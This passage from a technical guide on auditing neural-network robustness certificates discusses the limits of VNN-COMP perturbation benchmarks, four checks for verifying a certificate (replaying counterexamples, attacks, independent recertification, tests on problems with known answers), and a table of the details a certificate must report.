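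The perturbation set may leave out changes that happen in use. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can turn a black pixel white wherever there is a sharp edge, an L∞ distance of 1, so a certificate at 8/255 does not cover it. Several VNN-COMP benchmarks try to describe more realistic changes, but their limits need careful reading:

- MetaRoom covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. For each pixel, it takes the lowest and highest brightness during the movement and permits every combination. A proof therefore covers the whole movement, but a violation may be an image that no camera would produce.
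- The distribution-shift benchmark uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. A proof covers only images that this network can generate.
- safeNLP converts variants of a sentence into lists of 30 numbers and covers the smallest box that contains them. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and many points inside it correspond to no sentence.

### Four checks on a finished certificate

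An auditor should first replay any counterexamples, because each takes only one run of the network. The run should start from the original input, include all preprocessing and use the deployed software and hardware. The auditor confirms that the input lies within the stated limits and that s ≥ 0.

The next check is to attack the certified region, including on the deployed system. One confirmed violation refutes an exact certificate, but not one that only limits the probability of a violation. For randomised smoothing, an attack counts as a violation only if it changes the smoothed classifier's vote. Strong attacks missed all 206 counterexamples in SoundnessBench, so a failed attack adds only modest support for the certificate.

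The auditor should then repeat the certification independently. For an exact certificate, this means using another verifier that does not share the first one's main libraries, or at least rerunning the first in 64-bit arithmetic. For a statistical certificate, it means drawing new samples with a new random seed. Suppose 29,956 samples with no violations supported an upper limit of 0.0001 on the violation rate at 95% confidence. Even if the limit is correct, a new sample of the same size may contain about three violations. Ten or more would be strong evidence against the limit, because that many would occur only about once in 900 attempts if it were correct.

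Finally, the auditor runs the same software with the same settings on problems with known answers. SoundnessBench and the 3-SAT networks in VNN-COMP suit exact verifiers. The small example network can expose simpler mistakes. An exact verifier must prove the property for c = 2.5 and report a violation for c = 2, where s only just reaches zero. To test a sampling tool, the auditor can compute a 95% upper limit 1,000 times for c = 1.8. The limit should fall below the true probability of 0.0525 in no more than about 50 runs. For multi-level splitting, the function with a broad peak and a narrow spike is a better test, because the example network has no separate peak to miss.

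### What a certificate must state

These checks require knowing exactly what was certified and how. The table lists the necessary details, using an exact certificate for c = 2.5 and a sampling certificate for c = 1.9996 as examples.

| Item | Exact certificate | Sampling certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Fingerprint (hash) of the model file, c = 2.5 | Fingerprint of the model file, c = 1.9996 |
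| Preprocessing | None | None |
| Deployed arithmetic | float32, with software version and device | float32, with software version and device |
| Original input and label | (0, 0), constant class | (0, 0), constant class |
| Perturbation set and units | L∞ radius 1, in original input units | L∞ radius 1, in original input units |
| Violation | s ≥ 0, ties included | s ≥ 0, ties included |
| Claim | No violation in the set | Violation probability at most 0.001 for uniform inputs |
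| Confidence level | Not applicable | 95%, for one planned test |
| Allowance for rounding | Error below 0.000001, margin at least 0.5 | Samples run on the deployed system |
| Procedure | Verifier, version and settings | Sampling program, version and random seed |
| Evidence | Proof tree with three final cases | 2,995 independent samples, no violations |
| Earlier attempts | Other radii and networks tried | All previous tests, including failures |
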